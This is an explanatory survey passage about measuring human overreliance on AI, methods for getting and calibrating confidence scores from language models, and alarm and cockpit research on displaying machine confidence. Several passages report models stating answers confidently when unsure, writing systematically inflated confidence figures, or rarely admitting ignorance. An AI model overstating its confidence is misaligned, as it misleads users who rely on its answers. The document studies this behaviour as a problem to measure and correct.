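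In the example with 100 questions, the two rates also leave out the 56 on which the user and the model were both right or both wrong. If a low confidence score made the user rethink one of the eight shared mistakes and correct it, neither rate would change. Schemmer and colleagues regard such a correction as collaboration, not reliance, but prompting it could be one of the benefits of a confidence display.

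### Separating two sources of loss

RAIR and RSR can also fall when a sensible choice turns out badly. Guo and colleagues' baseline and benchmark, described earlier, avoid this because they are based on expected payoffs. Guo and colleagues add a third reference point, the best possible result for someone with the same reliance level as the participant, meaning how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree.

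Suppose a user and a model disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. Given the evidence, the model is 90% likely to be right on 60 of them, and the user is 90% likely to be right on the other 40. The user follows the model 80 times, on 55 of the 60 and 25 of the 40.

| How the user chooses | Times the user follows the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the model (baseline) | 100 | 58 |
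| Makes the best possible choices (benchmark) | 60 | 90 |
| Makes the best choices while following the model 80 times | 80 | 74 |
| Chooses as this user did | 80 | 66 |

The user falls 24 decisions short of the benchmark. Following the model too often accounts for 16 of these (90 − 74), which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. Following it in the wrong cases accounts for the other 8 (74 − 66), which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by 32, the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which gives 50% and 25%.

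The two losses may need different remedies. Telling users how accurate the model is overall might reduce reliance loss. Reducing discrimination loss requires information that varies from answer to answer, such as a good confidence score. Guo and colleagues caution that a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. People relied on the AI too much, but most of their loss in performance came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations did not help because they made people rely on the AI too much. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even perfect choices about when to follow it would hardly have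 beaten always following it. Guo and colleagues conclude that this experiment was poorly suited to studying whether a person and an AI could do better together. A researcher with a pilot set of unaided answers can check for this problem before recruiting more participants.

The method only works if people's unaided answers are available, and it assumes that they finally choose either their own answer or the AI's. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every question is a different text, because no one can observe how often the AI is right on identical cases. Guo and colleagues therefore give an upper estimate, which treats the outcomes in the data as known in advance, and a lower estimate, which groups similar cases.

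### Choices that distort the result

Researchers often choose questions on which the model fails unusually often, to observe overreliance. The hotel-review classifier was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues showed each person eight right verdicts and eight wrong ones. This makes caution look more useful than it would be at the model's usual accuracy. If half of the 100 answers in the worked example were wrong, and users accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, display A would reduce the number of correct decisions by only 2 instead of 8, and display B would increase it by 7.4 instead of 2.2.

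Researchers can weight the results to match the error rate in real use, but this doesn't correct for any change in behaviour that so many errors caused. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) accounts for the model's error rate by multiplying how often people rely on confident wording by how often the model words a wrong answer confidently. The resulting risk was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

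A realistic set of questions may produce too few wrong answers to estimate the false-alarm rate, which is how often people accept a wrong answer. Someone who sees 20 answers from a model that is 80% accurate sees only about four wrong ones. To estimate a false-alarm rate near 50% to within five percentage points, researchers need about 385 independent decisions about wrong answers, and so more than 1,900 decisions in all. They also need many different wrong answers, because one unusually convincing error shown to hundreds of people could dominate the result.

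In the worked example, display A did harm when users who rejected an answer had to rely on their own knowledge. It would be useful if they could check the answer instead. Suppose a check always finds the right answer and, as in the previous section, a check costs 10 and an accepted error costs 100. Without a display, users would accept 16 errors and make 12 checks, at a total cost of 1,720. With display A, they would accept 12 errors and make 32 checks, at a total cost of 1,520.

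In the hotel-review experiment, a perfect score added €1.92 to a base payment of €5.83. This gave participants a reason to try, but the experiment cannot show whether they would require more confidence before acting on an answer that could hurt someone. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people are less likely to overrely on AI when getting the right answer matters more. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, they note that 20 recruited novices and seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one.

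Most of the measures in that review treat each interaction separately, so they show little about how reliance develops with use. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that the final error rate it uses can miss changes in reliance even within a single task. It suggests also recording how long people examine an answer and how quickly they accept it.

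Reliance is also difficult to measure in conversations, because people may not simply accept or reject an answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's answer can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. Before the test starts, researchers need to decide how to score someone who keeps the correct part of an answer and drops the rest.

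A display can be tested with ratings or with a proxy task, which is an easier stand-in for the real task, such as predicting what an AI will decide. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results on proxy tasks predict results on real ones. They showed people photographs of meals and asked about the fat content. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time provided explanations, which were either pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

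In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's verdict. They trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals than when it listed ingredients (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale), and 62% preferred seeing similar meals. In the real task, people judged the meals themselves with the AI's help. The 65 who saw explanations trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (3.68 against 3.44), and 63% preferred the lists. But when the AI was wrong, they reached the right answer only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists, compared with 63% with the similar meals. A designer who went by trust ratings from the real task would therefore have chosen the display with which people caught fewer of the AI's errors.

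The experiment concerned explanations for one simple task, so it does not show that ratings always mislead. But the proposed reason for its result could also apply to confidence displays. People had to study the explanations to do the proxy task, but could ignore them when making their own decisions. Asking participants how likely an answer is to be right may likewise make them attend to a score they would otherwise skip. Asking people to think aloud may also have this effect. When 11 people did the real task while describing their thoughts, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task.

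## Getting a confidence estimate from a language model

A language model's answer does not come with a confidence score, so anyone who wants to display one has to obtain it separately. The score can come from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, from asking the model about its answer, from comparing several answers to the same question, or from a program trained to predict errors. The choice depends partly on access, because some companies show customers only the model's text, while anyone can inspect a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public.

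| Source of the score | What the designer needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | A model that reveals them | Almost none |
| P(True) | Token probabilities, or only text if the model writes the number | One more call to the model |
| Written number | Only text | A few more words |
| Agreement among samples | Only text, and a way to match answers | One call per sample, plus the matching |
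| Probe | The model's internal states and a set of graded answers | Almost none after training |
| Separate estimator | The text of the answers and a set of graded answers | One run of the estimator |

### Probabilities of the answer's tokens

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the model's confidence in its answer.

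The probability of a free-form answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. An answer of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 95%, has a probability of about 36%. Researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which would be 95% here. They also use entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over the possible next tokens. Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, point out that such measures don't require the model to generate extra answers, so a system can use them while the model is still writing.

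When the score fails, it is typically because it reflects the answer's wording as well as its content. If the model could phrase a correct answer in five ways, each phrasing may get a low probability.

### Asking the model about its own answer

In the P(True) method (Kadavath et al., 2022), the user first has the model answer a question, then gives it the question and answer in a second prompt and asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the token "True". If the provider hides token probabilities, the user can ask the model for a number instead.

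A model can write a confidence estimate along with its answer, which takes little extra computation. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that these estimates could be better calibrated than token probabilities for models trained to follow instructions. Later evaluations found that the estimates were systematically too high and depended heavily on the prompt.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn from text how people talk about confidence, which is different from learning how often those people are right. This explains how a model's written confidence estimate could be wrong, but doesn't show that it must be.

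A model's confidence rating can change with the prompt even when the answer stays the same. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had two models rate their own fixed answers again after changing only how the prompt asked for the rating. One new prompt asked for the chance that the answer was right, and the other asked for the chance that it was wrong. The scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 80%. A user with that threshold would have treated those answers differently because of a prompt change they never saw.

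### Agreement among repeated samples

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A program can send the question to the model several more times and use the share of new answers that match the original as the confidence estimate for that answer.

Matching by exact wording would count "10 cents" and "$0.10" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, first groups the samples by meaning. One way to do this is to put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. If *p*ᵢ is the share of samples in group *i*, the entropy is

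*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

Semantic entropy is zero when all the samples mean the same thing. If six of ten samples mean 10 cents and four mean 5 cents, it is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67. This is a score for the question, so it is the same whichever answer the user sees. A designer who wants a score for the answer can use the share of samples with that meaning, which is 60% for 10 cents and 40% for 5 cents.

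### One question, three scores

Suppose we give a small model a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The model answers "10 cents", but the right answer is 5 cents. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Method | What the model does | Confidence in "10 cents" |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Gives 45% to "10 cents", 40% to "$0.10", 7% to "ten cents" and 8% to versions of "5 cents" | 45% |
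| P(True) | Gives 30% to "True" when asked whether "10 cents" is true | 30% |
| Agreement by meaning | Writes "10 cents" five times, "$0.10" four times and "ten cents" once in ten samples | 100% |

The token probability is low merely because the model divides a 92% probability among several wordings of the same wrong answer. P(True) is low for a better reason, perhaps that the mistake is easier to detect once the answer is written. With the 90% threshold from the earlier examples, a user would accept the answer if they relied on the agreement score, but check it if they relied on either of the other two.

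Grouping the ten samples by meaning instead of exact wording lowers their entropy from 0.94 to zero. This removes the false disagreement between wordings, but it also leaves no sign of doubt.

Real models also repeat their mistakes. Meyer and colleagues gave trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then sampled three more answers to each question. DeepSeek got nine questions wrong, and all three samples repeated the mistake on four of them. Sonnet got eight wrong, and all three samples repeated the mistake on two. More samples would not help when a model strongly favors a false answer, since sampling mostly changes the wording.

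### Probes and separate estimators

Between reading a question and writing a token, a model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small program, often a linear formula, that predicts from these numbers whether the model's answer is correct. To build one, a researcher collects questions with known answers, records the model's hidden states, grades its answers and fits the probe. A separate estimator can make the same prediction from the text of the question and answer, so it works with closed models.

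The model computes its token probabilities from the last hidden state, so that state contains at least as much information as the probabilities do. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a very small model was asked a maths question. All the sampled answers gave the same wrong result, but the hidden state resembled those of uncertain answers. A probe of the hidden state might therefore have caught this error, which could not be detected from the agreement between answers.

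*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) gives broader evidence than that single illustration, but the evidence is less direct because it concerns human disagreement rather than model error. The paper uses probes to predict how much people disagreed about the answer to a question. For one model, Gemma 2 9B, the predictions from hidden states had a correlation of about 0.6 with human disagreement, while the best measure based on token probabilities reached 0.32.

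Probes and separate estimators typically fail on questions unlike those in their training data. For example, they may learn that a model is weak at chemistry without learning to recognise a wrong answer about tax.

### How well current models report their confidence

The trivia experiment also compared the methods on the 99 questions left after the researchers dropped one with a disputed answer. In this experiment, the models wrote their P(True) scores as numbers.

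| Score | DeepSeek Flash: AUC | DeepSeek Flash: ECE | Claude Sonnet 5: AUC | Claude Sonnet 5: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number written with the answer | 0.956 | 0.03 | 0.937 | 0.05 |
| P(True) | 0.920 | 0.13 | 0.959 | 0.07 |
| Agreement with three samples | 0.765 | 0.06 | 0.790 | 0.14 |
| Average of written number and agreement | 0.973 | 0.03 | 0.926 | 0.07 |

The method that needed the least computation did very well, and averaging its score with agreement did not reliably improve it. P(True) underestimated DeepSeek's accuracy, averaging 78% when 91% of the answers were right. However, each model made only eight or nine errors, so a single error can change an AUC by more than 0.1. The test also put agreement at a disadvantage, because three samples allow only four possible scores and the matching relied on lists of accepted wordings instead of meaning, so the results don't establish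 how well semantic entropy works.

Results are less favourable on harder questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could know the answer to. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several reasonably accurate models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating the true odds of being right.

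A language model can give poor confidence estimates by always stating high confidence. On four-option questions, a model that guesses at random and states 25% confidence has a Brier score (the mean squared error of its stated confidence, where lower is better) of 0.19. A model that is right 60% of the time but always states 95% scores 0.36, because each wrong answer has a squared error of 0.90.

Developers' reports often measure abstention, which is whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results on AA-Omniscience, which tests models on factual questions without web access. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57, slightly below the earlier Mythos 5, but the difference was within the margin of error. It abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers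 and more wrong ones.

A net score like this can hide differences that matter to users. A model with 70% right and 13% wrong scores 0.57, and so does one with 60% right and 3% wrong. The scoring also favours answering whenever the chance *p* of being right is above 50%, since an answer then earns 2*p* − 1 > 0 on average. A user with a threshold of 90% would want the model to abstain much more often, or at least to mark its doubtful answers.

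A model that knows more facts won't necessarily admit when it doesn't know an answer. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but 15th on the same test for avoiding wrong answers when it could have admitted ignorance. In July, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer that it was unsure of. A confidence display based on the tone of those answers would have misled users.

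### What post-training does to confidence

A chatbot starts as a base model, which learns to predict the next token of existing text and is rewarded for accurate probabilities. Developers then train it on examples of instructions and good responses, which is called instruction tuning. This stage rewards particular responses, which may make the model's probabilities more extreme than its accuracy justifies.

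In a 2026 study, Moore and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of 15 open models. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, many measures of token probability were significantly less well calibrated after tuning. The probability of the chosen letter was well calibrated for most models, but it was badly misleading for the tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. When the models answered the same questions in their own words, calibration was good overall, and some measures improved with tuning.

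Instruction tuning therefore does not always damage calibration, and its effect depends on the measure used and the question format. The study tested only small models, with at most 13 billion parameters, and did not test written confidence, so we can't use its results to judge how far to trust a percentage from a current commercial chatbot.

Developers can also train a model to report better confidence estimates. In reinforcement learning, the model tries responses and receives rewards that can depend on how well its stated confidence matches the outcome. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies an obstacle to this training. If a model almost always writes 95%, it rarely tries 60%, so it has little chance to learn when 60% would earn a better reward. The paper proposes first training the model on examples that change which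 numbers it tends to write.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

A designer who can't retrain the model can still correct its scores. Temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and others popularised in 2017, does this with a single number, *T*. To correct a single score, it converts the probability into odds, raises the odds to the power 1/*T* and converts the result back. If *T* is 2, it takes the square root of the odds. A score of 95% has odds of 19, whose square root is about 4.4, so it becomes 81%. A score of 80% becomes 67%, and 50% stays the same. A *T* below 1 makes the scores more extreme, which helps if the model is underconfident.

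The designer chooses the *T* that fits best on held-out questions (graded questions not used to train the model). As with the relabelled toy set, this can reduce the ECE but does not change the AUC.

Temperature scaling adjusts scores with a single number, so it cannot correct every pattern of error. In the toy set, 90% has to become 80% and 60% has to become 40%, but no temperature can turn 60% into 40% because scores above 50% stay above 50%. Platt's 1999 method can also shift all the scores up or down, and here dividing the odds by 2.25 gives exactly 80% and 40%.

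Ten answers would be far too few in practice. If the true accuracy at some score is 80%, a sample of 100 graded answers estimates it to within about eight percentage points, and 400 to within about four. The grades must also be right. Meyer and colleagues inspected every apparent error in their trivia test and found that four of DeepSeek's correct answers and three of Sonnet's had been automatically marked as wrong. For example, the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model had correctly answered eight. A confident correct answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence, so a designer who trusted the key would lower scores that were already accurate.

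A correction that works well on one set of questions may not work on another. Suppose a designer grades 100 answers that all have a score of 80%, half of them about geography and half about tax. The model gets 48 of the geography answers and 32 of the tax answers right, 80 in total, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. But for an accountant who asks only about tax, a score of 80% means a 64% chance of being right. No single correction of the score can fix this, because answers on both topics have the same score. The designer needs either a separate correction for each topic or a method that scores the two topics differently.

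Calibration can also fail on a different kind of judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding from a test with teams of scientists that Claude Mythos 5.2 was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". The model overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Correcting its confidence using trivia questions would not reveal this.

### Confidence in an agent's work

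An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, often using tools such as a search engine. Users mostly want to know whether the whole task will succeed, but confidence scores for each step are not enough to determine this. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all go right, and the agent gives a perfectly calibrated confidence of 95% for each. If errors are independent, the task succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If all the errors fall in the same few attempts, it succeeds 95% of the time. If no attempt contains more than one error, it succeeds only 50% of the time.

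*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) proves that calibration at each step does not guarantee calibration for the whole task. In its experiments with four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, errors at different steps were related, so multiplying the step scores would not have given a reliable estimate for the task. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Part of the difficulty is that tools can return bad data and websites can change, which a model can't detect by examining its own answer.

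Averaging over a whole task can also hide changes in calibration during the task. Suppose an agent always states 80% confidence, but success follows 90% of its early scores and 70% of its late ones. With equal numbers of early and late scores, the overall success rate is 80% and the ECE is zero. A user deciding near the end whether to let the agent continue would rely on a score that is ten points too high. Lin and colleagues found this kind of late overconfidence in their data and propose measuring calibration separately at fixed points along the task.

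### What the designer must record

A score of 80% means little unless the reader knows what event it refers to, such as an answer being correct, one claim within it being correct, or an agent completing a whole task. For models that reason at length before answering, it also matters when the estimate is made. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before the reasoning, which estimates whether the model can solve the question, from confidence after it, which estimates whether the model's answer is right. A model that usually solves a type of problem may still have made an obvious slip this time, so the first score could be high and the second low.

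The record should also state how many questions the calibration data included, what kinds they were, and who graded the answers. For an assistant that answers payroll questions, a useful entry might be "chance that the answer agrees with the staff handbook, calibrated on 400 questions from employees, graded by two payroll clerks". Anyone who later wanted to use the scores for tax law questions could see that nobody had tested them on that subject.

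The record should give the exact model version, the prompt that asks for the score and any sampling settings. Changing the prompt alone moved some answers across the 80% threshold in the trivia experiment, and Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5. After an update, the designer should rerun the graded questions before showing users the old scale.

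## What research on alarms and cockpit aids found about showing machine confidence

An alarm in a cockpit or control room is a simple confidence display, because a fault is more likely when the alarm sounds than when it is silent. Human factors researchers have tested for decades how operators respond to such uncertain signals, and whether they respond better when the signal also shows how likely it is to be right.

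### Ignored alarms and trusted mistakes

An alarm goes off when a measurement, such as an engine's oil temperature, passes a threshold. A sensitive threshold catches nearly every fault but causes many false alarms. Designers usually choose a sensitive threshold because missing a fault seems worse than a false alarm. Since faults are rare, most alarms may then be false.

Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, simulated an alarm that checked two engines every second for 30 minutes. It caught all 18 faults but also gave 82 false alarms, on about 5% of the nearly 1,800 checks when nothing was wrong. The 30 students in the experiment, who also had other tasks, looked into only 56% of the real alarms and 54% of the false ones, which looked and sounded the same. Researchers call this loss of response the "cry wolf" effect.

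A machine that is usually right causes the opposite problem. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, describes pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. It also describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

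Parasuraman and Riley named these problems in 1997. Misuse means relying on automation inappropriately, often by unknowingly violating an assumption it depends on, such as the assumption that its position signal works. Disuse means rejecting automation that could have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automatic controllers. The terms roughly match overreliance and underreliance, but misuse is a little broader, because someone who asks a payroll assistant about criminal law is misusing it even if the answer is right.

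### Why people match their responses to an alarm's reliability

Operators rarely know an alarm's threshold, so they go by how often it seems to be right. Many respond to about the same share of alarms as they think are real, which researchers call probability matching. If they think 60% of the alarms are real, they respond to about 60%.

Matching is most common when alarms are moderately reliable. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) found that only 8% of participants responded to nearly every alarm when half the alarms were real, compared with 90% when nine in ten were real. When fewer than 40% were real, many more participants ignored nearly all of them.

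Matching is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes real alarms from false ones. Suppose 30% of alarms are real, and missing a fault is as bad as responding to a false alarm. Someone who ignores every alarm is wrong 30% of the time, while someone who matches by responding to a random 30% is wrong 42% of the time (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3). But ignoring every alarm means missing every fault the alarms detect, and responding to every alarm takes time from other work, so responding to some of them can feel like a reasonable compromise.

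People respond to displayed percentages in a similar way. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), had 41 students look for a target in simulated radar images. Each image appeared for one second, followed by a detection aid's confidence that it contained a target. The confidence was accurate, so 75% of the images marked 75% contained a target, and likewise at 50% and 25%. When the images were clear, participants reported a target in 77% of those marked 75%, 52% of those marked 50% and 34% of those marked 25%.

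Spain and Bliss see a drawback in this, because participants reported targets in 63% of the empty images marked 75% but in 26% of those marked 25%. However, we would expect some increase even if participants used the score well, since a doubtful shape is more likely to be a target when the aid is 75% confident. There were also fewer empty images marked 75%, so each participant made about four false reports on them, compared with about five on those marked 25%.

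### Likelihood alarms

If people's response to an alarm depends on its reliability, a designer can separate the more reliable alarms from the less reliable ones. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this idea in 1988 with a "likelihood alarm display", which signals how likely an event is instead of only switching on or off.

Participants did two tasks at once. The main task was tracking, which takes continuous small corrections. In the second, they watched four numbers and decided whether the numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system used a coloured light or a synthetic voice to indicate the likelihood of a signal at one of four levels, two for alerts and two for non-alerts. Monitoring systems of this kind could improve performance on both tasks. Participants used the likelihood information in their decisions, and it helped them divide their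 attention without necessarily adding to their load.

Bustamante and Bliss measured the benefit by giving the same students a graded version of their engine alarm. It again produced 100 alarms, 18 of them real, but split them into 84 yellow warnings (4 real) and 16 red danger signals (14 real). Students now looked into 80% of the real alarms, up from 56%, and 27% of the false ones, down from 54%. In a half-hour session, they investigated about four more real faults and 22 fewer false alarms. The graded alarm was no better at detecting faults, but it showed students which alarms were more likely to be real.

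Graded alarms, also called likelihood alerts, don't always help. Colcombe ran four experiments with a cockpit display of nearby air traffic and found that these alerts did not offset the harm a sensitive threshold did to people's other tasks. In experiments with student pilots, Wickens and Colcombe also found no benefit (*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*).

### How many levels to show

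Alarms with more levels give more information, but users may not act on it. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared alarms with two, three and four levels, counting the green "ok" light as one. In the study, 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which 30 of every 100 containers were faulty. They had five seconds to decide whether to repair each container, using only the alarm, while also calculating orders for chemicals. They lost two points for each missed fault and each unnecessary repair.

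All three alarms gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, and 43% of the alerts were real. With three levels, 88% of the red alerts and 29% of the yellow ones were real. With four levels, 88% of the red alerts, 50% of the amber ones and 18% of the yellow ones were real. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these rates and from how often participants responded.

| Levels | Alerts that participants responded to | Wrong decisions about alerts | Fewest possible |
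|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 38 of 68 red | about 35 | 29 |
| Three | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | about 22 | 17 |
| Four | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | about 18 | 17 |

Each added level led to significantly fewer wrong decisions. The improvement came mainly from fewer unnecessary repairs, and the number of missed faults did not fall significantly.

The fourth level helped because participants with three levels had been responding to about a quarter of the yellow alerts, more or less at random. Once the least reliable alerts had their own colour, participants ignored nearly all of them. The fourth level could not have helped someone who already made the best use of three, because half of the amber alerts were real, which made responding to them and ignoring them equally good choices.

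People may have been turning four levels back into two by treating yellow as green and amber as red. The same three researchers tested this in a 2020 experiment with 60 students. They repeated the comparison and added a fourth alarm with two levels and a more conservative threshold. It stayed silent whenever the four-level alarm would have shown yellow, so 69% of its alerts were real.

People using the conservative alarm missed significantly fewer faults than any other group and were significantly better at telling faulty containers from good ones. The four-level alarm came second on both measures, but it was significantly better than the sensitive two-level alarm only at telling the containers apart. Ten of the 14 people using four levels ignored most yellow alerts, and half responded to nearly every amber one.

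At the rates above, the conservative alarm would miss about seven of the 30 faulty containers, and the sensitive alarm would miss one. Users of the conservative alarm still missed fewer faults overall because they responded to every alert, whereas users of the sensitive alarm ignored many correct alerts.

This result depends on the penalties, which were the same for both kinds of mistake. With the penalties from the earlier examples, 100 for an accepted error and 10 for a check, a user who responded to every alert would have a total penalty of 1,040 per 100 items with the conservative alarm and 780 with the sensitive one. But a user who responded to 38 of the sensitive alarm's 68 alerts would have a total of about 1,760. So the designer has to predict how often people will respond before choosing a threshold.

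### Lee and See's model of trust

Alarm experiments mostly study one signal at a time. Lee and See's 2004 model covers automation more generally. It describes how closely people's trust matches what a system can do, and what information they base that trust on. We can turn each part of the model into a question about a confidence display.

| Part of the model | Meaning | Question about a confidence display |
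|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Trust matches the system's capability | Do users expect about as many right answers as the model gives? |
| Resolution | Trust changes as much as capability does | Do users trust answers scored 95% much more than answers scored 65%? |
| Functional specificity | Trust differs between parts of the system | Can users see that the model is weaker on tax than on geography? |
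| Temporal specificity | Trust follows changes over time | Can users see when confidence drops partway through a task? |
| Performance | What the system does and how reliably | How often have answers with this score been right? |
| Process | How the system works | How did the program calculate the score? |
| Purpose | Why the designers built the system | What kinds of question is the score meant for? |

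A user's trust can have good calibration but poor resolution, or the reverse, much as a model's scores can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly. Suppose a model gets 95% of geography questions and 65% of tax questions right. A user who expects 82% and 78% has the right average for an even mix of the two, but greatly underestimates the difference between them. That user will check too many geography answers or too few tax answers.

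The last three rows concern the basis of trust, and a user can be right about one and wrong about another. The interviewee who thought high confidence meant the system had verified its answer misunderstood the process.

Lee and See warn that making information available is not enough to produce appropriate trust. People also judge a system by its reputation, the category it seems to belong to and how they feel about it. In one experiment they cite, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that overstated the alarms' reliability counteracted the effect.

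The way an aid is described can have a similar influence. Spain and Bliss told some participants that their detection aid was advanced and others that it was obsolete, although its confidence was equally accurate for both groups. When the images were poor and the aid's confidence was 75%, people reported a target in 85% of images if they had been told the aid was advanced and 74% if they had been told it was obsolete. With clear images, the description made no significant difference. A familiar brand name might similarly affect how people read a chatbot's confidence, especially when they can't judge the answer themselves.

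The model is a framework drawn from many kinds of research, including studies of trust between people. It can help a designer notice what a display leaves out, but it doesn't predict how much a given change would improve reliance.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

People compare their trust in a machine with their confidence in themselves when deciding whether to use it. Mehrotra and colleagues recount a 1994 study by Lee and Moray of operators running a simulated plant. The operators tended to use the automatic controls when they trusted them more than their own ability to run the plant by hand, and to take manual control when their self-confidence was higher than their trust.

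Two people can therefore trust a chatbot equally and still use it differently. If an accountant and a trainee both expect it to be right 80% of the time, the accountant may ignore it because she expects to be right 90% of the time herself, while the trainee, who expects to be right 60% of the time, may accept its answers. If the accountant is actually right only 70% of the time, she will reject too many answers even if the chatbot's displayed confidence is accurate and she believes it. To correct this, the designer would also have to give users information about their own accuracy.

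Lee and See cite a driving study in which people who trusted neither the automated hazard signs nor themselves had a higher workload. A chatbot user who trusts neither the chatbot nor their own judgment needs a way to check the answer more than they need a more precise confidence score.

### Changing confidence in the cockpit

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes the experiment closest to a modern confidence display. The flight simulator study examined an aid that used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle ice on their aircraft. Ice can cause a stall, in which the aircraft loses lift. The pilot has to identify correctly whether the stall comes from ice on the wings or on the tail, because the two call for nearly opposite responses.

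Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator that moved like an aircraft. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw the aid's continually updated confidence in its own performance and how that confidence had changed over time.

Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The reversals suggest that the display helped by showing pilots when the aid was unsure, which gave them a reason to watch for signs that their first response was wrong.

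Both groups had information about reliability, so the benefit came from learning how reliability varied from case to case. The participants were experts doing a realistic version of their own job, which strengthens the evidence. But each group had only 15 pilots, and the experiment can't show whether the current level of confidence or its recent trend made the difference.

In another experiment on icing aids, Sarter and others compared status displays, which describe the condition of the aircraft, with command displays, which tell the pilot what to do. Both kinds helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than they did with no aid, especially if they had a command display or the icing was unfamiliar. This is a reason for a chatbot to describe what it found before giving advice it is unsure of, such as telling a user to sign a contract.

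### What carries over to chatbots

None of these experiments used a chatbot, so how far their results apply to chatbots depends on how similar the conditions are. The benefit of showing confidence case by case is the finding most likely to carry over. Unlike a score that distinguishes good answers from doubtful ones, a general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is the same for every answer. It gives users even less information than the overall reliability figure that McGuirl and Sarter's comparison group had.

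Showing only a few confidence levels may also work for chatbots, because people given four alarm levels often acted as if they had two. But everyone in those experiments faced the same penalties, so one threshold for acting could suit them all. Chatbot users have different stakes, so a few fixed levels may not match their thresholds. Experiments with chatbots would have to test whether a number serves these users better.

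The participants, mostly students apart from the instructor pilots, were also much better prepared than most chatbot users. Wiczorek and colleagues gave theirs 100 practice trials with a sound after every mistake, then told them exactly how reliable each kind of alert was. Someone who sees "medium confidence" beside a chatbot's answer may never learn how often such answers are right, and people seldom discover a wrong answer as quickly as pilots notice a stall.

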